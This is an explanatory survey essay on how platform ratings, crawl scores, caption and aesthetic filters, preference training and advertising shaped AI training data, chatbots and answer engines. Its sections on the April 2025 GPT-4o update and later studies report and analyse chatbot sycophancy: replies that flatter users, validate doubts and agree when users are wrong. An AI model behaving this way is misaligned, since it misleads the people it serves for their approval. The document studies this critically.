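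Search engine optimisers have noticed the role of these scores. In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, Burns (2026), who works for Common Crawl, describes a free tool that lets them track the scores of about 18 million domains. Some hope that more links will bring more visits from the crawler, more space in training corpora and eventually more recommendations from chatbots. It is plausible that links bring more crawler visits, but Burns treats their effect on chatbot recommendations as an open question, because well-linked sites may also be the most authoritative. If enough people build links for this reason, Common Crawl will face the problem that link farms created for Google.

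### Captions, thresholds and a few people's taste

Image generators learn from pictures with captions. LAION, a non-profit that the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021, assembled 5.86 billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl into a dataset called LAION-5B. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney learned partly from it. Buschek and Thorp calculated in *Models All The Way Down*, their March 2024 investigation of the dataset, that a person working full time would need 781 years to look at every picture for one second.

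LAION took its captions from alt text, the image descriptions in a web page's code that screen readers can read aloud to blind people. Fewer than 40 percent of images on the Web have alt text. Christo Buschek and Jer Thorp found that nearly 155 million of LAION's image-caption pairs came from Pinterest and 140 million from Shopify, where shop owners often write alt text to rank higher on Google. They conclude that the dataset reflects how search engines represent the world more than how people see it.

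LAION then checked each caption with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists match. LAION kept pairs that scored above 0.26 or 0.28, depending on the language. Raising these thresholds by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, or 16 percent of the dataset. The highest-scoring pairs were mostly images of text with captions that repeated the text.

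A further filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, selected attractive images. Schuhmann trained it on pictures that people had rated from 1 to 10. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings to three groups. About 60 percent of the pictures were photographs from dpchallenge.com, an online photography contest, with an average of 210 ratings each. Another 34 percent were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom gave 87 percent of those ratings. The remaining 6 percent were mainly logos, rated by 18 volunteers.

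The predictor multiplies each of CLIP's numbers for an image by a weight and adds up the results. LAION reports that more complex versions predicted people's ratings slightly better, but that this one gave the most appealing results "in our subjective view". The Netflix Prize judged entries only by their error, but here one man's judgment of the results outweighed it. LAION applied the predictor to its English-language images and published about 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5, of which about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on this collection, and Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney used 600 million images from it to refine its model.

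Buschek and Thorp joke that Midjourney's standard of beauty comes from "a handful of esoteric nerds" and a 65-year-old mechanical engineer in Wisconsin, one of the contest's busiest reviewers. The remark about the nerds is fair, since most of the AI images were rated by only one person. The engineer had less influence, because each photograph's score averaged about 200 people's votes. The voters were still a narrow group. Of the 50 most active reviewers, 41 gave a location, and 95 percent of these were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

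Jordan Taylor and colleagues tested the predictor on 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but no African, Islamic or Egyptian art. In a second collection, 208 of 214 street scenes by the French painter Edouard Cortès reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 479 by Salvador Dalí. Taylor and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white Western taste. But Greek and Roman art also had no image above 6.5, and European sculpture and decorative arts had only one in 37,709, which complicates that reading. The predictor clearly gives low scores to photographs of objects, which explains some of the gap between cultures, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They have stronger evidence that it gives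 higher scores to realistic pictures.

### Platform realism

In *Platform Realism*, the media scholar Roland Meyer uses the title phrase, borrowed from Jacob Birken, for the resulting "second-order aesthetic of generic images". The images are realistic in that they match what people already expect a picture to look like. According to Meyer, they are legible, because the generator makes them fit a written description, and plausible, because companies adjust their models to what users approve of. They also look like the past, because a model can only recombine pictures that existed when its training ended.

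When someone asks an image generator for a sunny afternoon in a park, it combines patterns learned from a great many captioned pictures of parks and produces a park that never existed, whereas a camera would record one park on one day. Meyer compares the generated image to a stock photograph, which also illustrates a general idea. For images of the past, his example is a series by the artist Boris Eldagsen in the "visual language of the 1940s". A model may have learned the look of that decade from news photographs of the time, but also from 1980s films and video games set in the 1940s. The result is what the critic Fredric Jameson called "pastness", a feeling of history without reference to particular events.

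Meyer's most useful idea for comparing generators with platforms is the "recursive algorithmization of taste". People rate pictures on a website, and a program learns to predict their ratings. Its predictions determine which pictures are used to train a generator, which then makes new pictures meant to please other people. A recommender system also predicts ratings, but it uses them to choose among existing pictures, whereas the predictions used in training a generator affect what new pictures look like.

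Meyer supports this with selected examples, such as images of families he generated with two versions of Midjourney a few months apart. The later version returned to showing white people as the norm. These examples illustrate his concept but can't show how common the look is, and many users deliberately ask for something stranger. Taylor's audit is stronger evidence that a filter favoured conventional realism. Neither work separates the filter's effect from the effect of adjustments companies make after training.

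### What training keeps and what it discards

If a developer adds the dishwasher discussion from Reddit to a corpus, a model trained on it can learn some of its patterns, such as the words that tend to follow "will not drain" and the way a helpful reply lists things to check. The model can also learn skills that nobody set out to teach. Radford and his co-authors found WebText sentences that quoted a French phrase and then translated it, which gave GPT-2 a few examples of translation to learn from. The training data also reflects users' taste, because upvotes and ratings have influenced which documents the model is trained on. Imbalances in the data carry over too, so a model trained on far more English than Swahili will usually write better in English.

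A web page mostly loses its author, date, links and context when it becomes training data. Software that extracts the page's text normally drops the addresses behind its links. Developers may keep a record of where each document came from, and LAION-5B is a list of image addresses, but the trained model contains no such list. During training, each document slightly changes a vast number of the model's internal values, and these changes mix with those from every other document. A name or date in the text can survive as a pattern in those values, most often when many pages repeat it. An ordinary forum user's advice about dishwashers affects how the model writes about them, but the model keeps no record of who gave the advice or whether it worked.

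The photography contest's members judged how well a picture suited a set theme, and contests on gloomy themes such as fear tended to produce lower scores. LAION lost this context when it averaged the votes for each picture and used the result as a measure of beauty in general. Reddit scores have the same weakness, since an upvote on a joke counts the same as an upvote on a repair manual.

Trained models retain some of the material they learned from. Language models can repeat passages that appeared many times in their training data, and researchers have recovered close copies of some training images from Stable Diffusion. This matters to authors and artists who have sued over copying.

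### Licences and lawsuits

OpenAI did not pay Reddit for the votes behind WebText. Once chatbots had made such data valuable, Reddit began to charge for it. In February 2024, as Reddit prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. Google and OpenAI both took licences that year. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow made agreements with the same two companies.

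Reddit has also sued companies that it accuses of taking posts without permission. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Reddit based the suit on its terms of service and related arguments, not copyright, because users keep the copyright in their posts. Anthropic disputed the claims. In October 2025 Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and three data-collection firms, alleging that they had obtained Reddit posts through Google's search results.

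Pasquinelli's description of Google as a rentier fits these contracts well. Reddit charges for access to posts and votes that users made for free, and the contracts give those users no share. Users got a forum in return, but most of them posted before anyone could have told them about the use of their contributions as training data.

Photographers and picture agencies have also sued. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled against a photographer who had sued LAION, holding that German law allowed LAION to copy his picture for scientific research. That reasoning does not automatically cover a company that sells an image generator. Some developers have responded to the disputes by revealing less about their training data. Stability AI named LAION as a source for the first Stable Diffusion, but described the data for a 2024 version only as "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data".

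### Newer quality filters

Reddit votes still help to select training text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of choosing web pages, got its best results from a simple classifier whose examples of good text were top-scoring answers from the Reddit community Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations, and a set of AI-written instructions and replies. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these examples consist largely of questions, instructions and answers, unlike the encyclopedias and books used by earlier filters. A web page now scores well if it resembles a popular Reddit answer or a chatbot's reply, and the number of links to the page is a poor guide to its score.

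*GneissWeb* (2025) reused this classifier for another corpus. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data behind its models, also used answers from Explain Like I'm Five in the filter for *Olmo 3* (2025), and added conversations between people and chatbots.

Other filters use a language model's ratings instead of votes. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, a language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller program learned to imitate its ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested that filter and two similar ones by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. Average scores rose with all three filters, and between 5 and 7 percent of the pages they would have rejected now passed. People who rated 100 of the pages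 scored them 0.77 points lower than a language model did, though the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the usual gap may be smaller. Site owners who want their pages included in a corpus could exploit these filters by imitating Wikipedia's style, much as site owners once repeated keywords for search engines.

"Quality" has a narrow meaning in this work. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training, which is a proxy for results on standard tests. One company's choices about data can also affect many models. Nvidia's public datasets make up about 70 percent of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026), a Korean model. They also supplied most of the updated English web text and code for another Korean model, according to the *A.X K2 Technical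 Report* (2026).

### How far the content is still the same

GPT-2 learned only from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The corpus for Olmo 3 is much broader, but most of it still comes from the Web. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reused that corpus, reports that it is 76 percent Common Crawl, 14 percent scientific PDFs and 7 percent computer code, and that most of the rest is mathematics. Wikipedia contributes 0.04 percent. It is more accurate to say that such a model learned from much of what search engines index than that it learned from social media.

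The balance has since moved towards synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, for which the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion. Most of these came from rephrasing, in which software selected good web pages and a language model rewrote them, for instance as questions and answers or in a teacher's tone. A rewritten page may still contain facts from someone's blog, but in different wording. Training on generated text carries its own risks, which matter more when nobody has selected the text.

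*It's All Training* (2026) went further and trained small models entirely on synthetic text expanded from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. One model had less knowledge of the world than a comparable model trained on web pages, and it declined more often to answer questions about subjects outside those articles (67 percent of the subjects, compared with 7 percent). These results are the best evidence that a useful model doesn't need to be trained on a copy of the Web. But volunteers wrote the Wikipedia articles, and the models that expanded them had presumably learned to write from web text.

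Developers also commission data. Firms such as Surge AI and Mercor recruit programmers, doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write problems, answer them and mark models' attempts. These specialists are paid and know what their work is for, whereas people on platforms post for their own reasons and a company later finds a use for their posts. Few companies publish how much commissioned material they use, so outsiders cannot say how the amount compares with web text.

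Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks departs furthest from platform ratings. The developer gives a model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests for the code. The model makes many attempts, a program checks them without any human votes, and training makes the successful methods more likely. After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued this training for 21 days on 224 processors, or about 4,700 processor-days. That was around 12 percent of the computing used in the main stage of learning from the corpus, which took about 40,700 processor-days. The extra run also started from a model that had already learned to read and write from the corpus. A program can check a proof or a piece of code far more easily than advice about a friendship.

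## 2022 to 2026: prompts, sampled answers and user ratings in chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users two months later. People who were used to typing keywords into a search engine could now type any question or instruction, called a prompt, and get a written reply. Unlike search engines and feeds, which select from existing items, a chatbot composes its reply after the prompt arrives, one token at a time.

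### Choosing from a catalogue and sampling an answer

At each step, the language model behind a chatbot takes the conversation so far and calculates a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(zₖ/T))

Here k is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T, the temperature, controls how predictable the choice is. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which engineers call sampling, then adds it to the reply and repeats.

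Suppose someone asks why a dishwasher will not drain, and the reply so far is "First, check the". At a temperature of 1, the model might give the next word a 50 percent probability of being "filter", 30 percent of being "hose" and 20 percent of being "pump". If ten people ask, about two will read about the pump first. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "filter" to 66 percent and cuts "pump" to about 11 percent.

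The vocabulary is a fixed list, often of 100,000 tokens or more, but there is no list of possible answers. Even 100,000 tokens can form 10⁵⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 tokens, far more than any computer could store. Nearly all of these are gibberish with a probability close to zero, but the sensible ones are still too numerous to list. Long answers are rarely repeated. Even if the model gave every token in a 200-token reply a probability of 90 percent, the chance of drawing the same reply again would be less than one in a billion.

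A social media platform can use the reactions of a post's first readers to decide whether to show it to more people. A chatbot's reply usually has only one reader, so the company cannot wait for other people to rate it. Ratings of old replies are therefore useful only if they help predict how people would rate future ones.

Image generators also sample their outputs. Meyer explains that they start from random noise and remove it in small steps, leaving a picture that matches the prompt.

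### Two readings of the prompt

Meyer argues that prompts "resemble search commands". In his view, a prompt narrows a huge space of possible pictures, and the user looks through a few results and tries different words, much as in an image search. People can also combine words that rarely occur together, which is how someone made the widely shared picture of the Pope in a puffy Balenciaga jacket.

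A chatbot may change a user's prompt before it reaches the model. Meyer describes how ChatGPT rewrote requests before passing them to OpenAI's image generator. It might, for example, add a picnic and ethnic diversity to a request for a "family". Google's Gemini apparently did something similar in early 2024, when it produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and Google suspended the feature after an outcry. A search engine can also add words to a query, but it returns pictures that other people made.

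Burkhardt and Rieder (2024), in *Foundation models are platform models*, accept that a prompt resembles a query but argue that prompting is also a form of programming, because a prompt specifies how to turn an input into an output. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Fine-tuning adapts it by changing its internal values, typically with thousands of examples. Prompting leaves those values unchanged, so many outsiders can use one model for different purposes at the same time. A developer can write a "base prompt" that precedes whatever the user types and turns a general model into an office assistant or a poetry generator, for example. Such a model meets Marc Andreessen's condition that a platform must be programmable.

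Some prompts even look like code. In Midjourney, typing "lonely::dog" makes the generator treat the two words as separate concepts. But a prompt may work nine times and fail the tenth, whereas ordinary programs normally give the same output for the same input. Sarah Burkhardt and Bernhard Rieder acknowledge this and place prompting somewhere between conversation and code. Their account fits a developer whose base prompt is used in a million other people's conversations, while Meyer's comparison fits someone who keeps rewording a request until a picture looks right.

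Rewording a prompt also gives the company information. The writer John Battelle called the record of what people type into search engines a "database of intentions", and Burkhardt and Rieder consider prompts an even richer one. Someone who repeatedly rewrites a request shows the company what they wanted and which replies fell short. This information helps companies with many users improve their models, which is part of Burkhardt and Rieder's argument about the power of the largest technology firms.

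### Bundles, grains and attention

*Google and TikTok rank bundles of information; ChatGPT ranks grains*, an essay in the newsletter Data Leverage, compares these systems by the size of what they rank. Google ranks web pages and TikTok ranks videos, which are bundles of information that people made. ChatGPT ranks tokens, which are much smaller, so the essay treats its output as "an evolution of 'ten blue links'". Ranking tokens makes it possible to generate a poem or a program on request, but training discards the record of who wrote what. According to the essay, ranking tokens also breaks most of the economic arrangements that gave people a reason to make the bundles.

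The comparison with a search engine ranking links is literally true of a single step, in which the model ranks the tokens in its vocabulary. But a single token is of little use on its own, and an answer is useful because of how its tokens fit together. Ranking therefore explains less about an answer than about a page of search results.

The essay accompanied a more formal work. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, define attentional agency as the ability to direct one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. Their model has a user, an "advocate" who wants to influence what the user sees, such as an advertiser, and a platform that orders the items. If U is the value of an ordering to the user and V its value to the advocate, the platform chooses the ordering with the highest expected value of:

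λU + (1 − λ)V

The weight λ runs from 0, where the platform serves only the advocate, to 1, where it serves only the user. "Pull" is the value the user gets divided by the most the platform could have given them, and "push" is the same ratio for the advocate.

Suppose a page has room for two items, and users give full attention to the first and half as much to the second. A user with a broken dishwasher values a repair guide at 10, a forum discussion at 6 and an advertisement for a new machine at 2. The advertiser values the advertisement at 10 and the other two items at 0.

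| Items in order | U | V | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide, discussion | 13 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Guide, advertisement | 11 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Advertisement, guide | 7 | 10 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

With λ at 0.6 the platform puts the advertisement second, and with λ at 0.5 it puts it first.

Zachary Wojtowicz and his co-authors expected generative AI to upset this arrangement. A chatbot that serves only the user can take the useful sentences from a web page and leave out its advertisements, so the site's owner gets nothing for them. The formal model fits this case well because the chatbot is rearranging pieces of existing sources, but the model fits a newly written poem less well. Both measures depend on what the platform predicts people will value, and Wojtowicz and his co-authors note that people sometimes value things that are bad for them. A chatbot that flattered someone who enjoyed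 flattery could score very well on pull.

### How ratings train a chatbot

A model trained only on a text corpus continues the text it is given, so it might follow a question about a dishwasher with three more questions, as on a forum page. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good replies, and then apply preference training. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for this last step in 2022 when it developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

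In its usual form, a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model, the reward model, learns to give every reply a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts which reply people will prefer:

Probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose reply A suggests cleaning the dishwasher's filter and scores 2.3, while reply B recommends calling a plumber and scores 1.3. From the gap of 1.0, the model predicts that 73 percent of raters will prefer A. It would predict 50 percent for a gap of 0 and 88 percent for a gap of 2.0. Training widens the gap a little if a rater chooses A and narrows it by more if the rater chooses B, because the model had assigned that choice a lower probability.

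The chatbot then writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually limit how much this training can change the chatbot, since it may otherwise learn to write replies that score well but don't please people.

Like the engagement scores that order feeds, this method predicts approval from recorded choices and applies the prediction to items nobody has reacted to yet. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like a response, and that their relative weights shape the model's behavior. X similarly chooses weights for likes and replies.

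But a feed learns largely from the person it serves, whereas a few dozen contractors can affect the replies everyone gets. In this respect the contractors resemble Google's quality raters. They also compare two whole replies deliberately, while most of a feed's data comes from people just watching videos. They can prefer a short, correct reply that ends the conversation, which a company trying to maximise time spent would have less reason to reward. Preference training also changes the text itself, much as picture ratings influence what image generators produce.

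These differences shrink when a company also trains its chatbot on ratings from ordinary users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the model behind it, with an updated version. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, giving people the answers they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, these answers flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

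OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. It had also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish how much weight each signal had in the reward, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user has a bad business plan. A reply that points out the flaw scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up, while a reply that praises the plan scores 0.5 and 0.9. The critical reply scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.58, if the thumbs count for 20 percent of the reward, but the praise scores higher, 0.70 to 0.55, if they count for 50 percent.

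OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway. The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a trial that uses them to measure quality.

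OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April, and late that night it changed the system prompt, a base prompt that the company itself writes, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode gives some support to Burkhardt and Rieder's comparison with programming, since a few new sentences changed the behaviour of a service used by hundreds of millions of people. But the new prompt did not fully undo what the model had learned in training.

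In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised more personalisation, including a choice of personalities. In the longer post-mortem, it added that behaviour problems could block future releases even when user tests look good. Both documents are the company's own accounts, written within days and without data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much from the other changes.

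### Whether people reward agreement

If OpenAI was right, people rate agreement more highly than they should. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked for this tendency in three datasets in which people compared chatbot replies. In one that Anthropic had gathered from paid crowdworkers, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 percent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a difference of 10.6 percentage points; the rest were ties. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on chatbots' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries.

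Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with true claims, as a good reply should. But for moral claims that did not deserve agreement, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters leaned against it by 2.3 points. The result seems to depend heavily on who rates the replies and what they are asked to do. None of the three collections contains ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the study neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's explanation.

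AI models can rate answers in place of people. Himaghna Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with an AI judge, which applied criteria that another model had written for desirable qualities such as supportiveness. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for 20 such qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models rewarded for the opposites. After ten steps, the gap had been a third of a percentage point. The researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to cause problems. Rewarding 20 randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects.

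In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A single thumbs-up does not show whether a user felt understood or found the advice useful.

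Companies do not seem to have catered much to this preference. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated how much various models flattered and agreed with users and found no substantial increase in sycophancy over time.

### Memory

A chatbot with memory saves notes about its users, for example that someone rents a flat and has two children. When that person returns, software adds some of the notes to the prompt. The model is the same for everyone. Unlike the lists of numbers a recommender keeps, these notes are ordinary sentences and can include the user's opinions and worries.

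Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such notes affect 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a chatbot to agree with invented users, and placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Because the users were invented and the messages were designed to elicit agreement, the results show how sensitive the models are to profiles but not how often they agree inappropriately in real conversations.

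*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that three memory systems produced more sycophancy than giving a model the earlier conversations in full. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from those conversations, possibly because a note can keep a user's opinion and drop the discussion around it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots with memory, also checks whether a chatbot will confirm that it remembers something it never stored.

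In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model wrote poor profiles. OpenAI said in its post-mortem that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. OpenAI promised more personalisation as a remedy, but a chatbot that has information about a user's views may echo them more readily.

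### Advertising beside the answer

In 2024, Wojtowicz and his co-authors wrote that most chatbots did not yet have clear "advocates". Advertisers have since taken on that role in ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026 with American users of its free and cheapest paid plans, *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports. By late August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which presents advertising as a way to help pay for free access. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers so far and 1.2 billion weekly users.

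ChatGPT's advertisements come from a catalogue, even when the answer is newly written. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a process much like the two stages of a feed. Software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers, then looks for matching advertisements. A language model selects candidates, further checks remove unsuitable ones, and an auction determines which advertisement appears below the reply and its price.

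OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. In the usual form of such an auction, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose a dishwasher maker bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5, and a repair service bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9. The repair service wins, with 2.7 against 2.0. It pays the bid that would have tied with its rival, 2.0/0.9, or about $2.22 per click.

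OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) says that advertisers do not receive users' conversations or personal details, and that ads do not shape ChatGPT's answers. The second claim is plausible because ads and answers run on separate software, but outsiders can't check it, just as they can't check whether a search engine slightly favours companies it is friendly with. The separation also doesn't determine how OpenAI trains the model. A business paid per view or per click earns more when people stay longer, which gives it a reason to reward replies that keep them talking.

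In *Advertising Built Generative AI. Now Comes the Remodel*, Battelle worries that advertising may influence chatbots as it influenced social media feeds. He considers feeds an early form of generative AI because they also learn from enormous amounts of data what to show each person next. This comparison ignores the difference between choosing a post and writing one, but his concern about incentives still applies because a company can train either system to hold people's attention.

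OpenAI has also tried letting advertisers take part in the conversation. In *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. Someone with a broken dishwasher could ask a manufacturer's chatbot whether to repair it or buy a new one.

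## 2023 to 2026: search engines that write answers

A chatbot that relies only on its training has no information about later events and usually cannot point to the page behind a statement. A search engine links to current pages, but people have to read them and put an answer together themselves. In 2023 companies began to combine the two in answer engines, which write an answer to a query, with or without links to sources. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing that February, and Google began a small trial of its own answer engine in May.

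Most answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, in which the software finds web pages that match the query, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to base its answer on them.

### From a question to a cited answer

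A language model first writes several queries related to the user's search, a step Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a search for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The model might write one query for "best herbicides for lawns", another about getting rid of weeds without chemicals, and a third about stopping them from growing.

The search engine runs these queries at the same time and retrieves pages from its usual index with its usual ranking systems. The signals that order ordinary results therefore also help determine which pages the model receives. The software then merges the lists of results. One common method, though not necessarily Google's, gives a page 1/(60 + r) points for each list it appears in, where r is its position in that list. Suppose a shop's page comes first for "best herbicides for lawns" but appears in no other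 list. It gets 1/61, or 0.016 points. A gardening club's page that comes fourth in all three lists gets 3/64, or 0.047 points, and ranks above the shop's page. A page can get into the answer this way even if it ranks poorly for the words the person typed.

A page on lawn care may have thousands of words but only a few about weeds, so software typically cuts the pages into short passages. It turns each passage and each query into a list of numbers, then keeps the passages that best match the query. Feeds find candidate videos in a similar way. Suppose the software keeps six passages. Two recommend a herbicide, two explain how to pull weeds by hand, one advises leaving the grass longer when mowing, and one is a gardener's forum post suggesting leaving the clover for the bees.

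The software puts these passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer. The answer might recommend a herbicide and a higher setting on the mower, and leave out the clover. This is a second selection, after the ranking, and the reader cannot see it. A results page also leaves out most of the Web, but someone who dislikes the first result can read the titles below it. A written answer does not list the passages the model received but did not use. It can also hide a disagreement between sources. If one gardener recommends spraying in March and another in May, the answer may recommend spraying in spring.

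Finally, the system attaches links. The model can cite the passage it is using after each sentence, or other software can look for pages that match the model's text. *AI features and your website*, an earlier version of Google's guide, explained that Google's models identify more supporting pages while they write. A link may therefore lead to a page that agrees with a sentence but was not its source. Google also ranks these links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) quotes a company vice president on improving "how we show and rank links" in AI answers. In November, Schwartz's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026) pointed to a new Google document on how the company chooses them.

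### AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT search

AI Overviews, one of Google's two kinds of written answer, are short summaries that usually appear above the ordinary results. Google introduced them to all US users in May 2024 and to more than 100 countries by the end of October. Google says a customised version of its Gemini model generates them in combination with its ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.

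AI Mode lets people converse with Google's search engine, asking follow-up questions without leaving Google. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that it began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers and opened to everyone in the US that May. By May 2026 it had more than a billion monthly users, whose queries were about three times as long as ordinary searches. That month Google connected its AI overviews to AI Mode, so that a follow-up question to an overview leads into AI Mode. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) also announced "information agents", which monitor the Web for news on a subject and send the user a written update.

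OpenAI added search to ChatGPT in October 2024. ChatGPT searches the Web when the user asks it to, or when the model predicts that a question needs current information. It then turns the prompt into search queries, sends them to search providers and writes a reply with links. Google adds an answer to a page of search results, but ChatGPT searches only during some conversations, so it is harder to decide whether the law should treat ChatGPT as a search engine.

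### Clicks with and without a summary

Website owners had let Google copy their pages because it sent them visitors. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) gave an early measure of how AI summaries affect that traffic, using browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025. These adults clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to search pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1 percent of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

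The researchers could not see the pages these people had seen, so they ran all 68,879 searches again in April and inferred from the new results who had seen a summary. Only 8 percent of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 60 percent of those that began with a question word. Someone who types the name of a bank wants to visit its site, while someone who asks how many feet are in a mile may need only the number. Part of the difference in clicks may therefore come from the type of search rather than the summaries.

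In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension removed it. The overviews therefore cut these clicks by about 38 percent. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, which makes it likely that the overviews caused the difference.

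The effect occurred mostly when the overview was at the top of the page. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen found no change in how often people searched or how easy they said it was to find information. Overviews may still be useful, since people may not notice saving 20 seconds. The participants were desktop users from a paid survey site, and people on phones may behave differently. A third group, which the extension sent to AI Mode for every search, clicked through to other sites even less. But many of its members dropped out or found ways around the extension, so that result is only suggestive.

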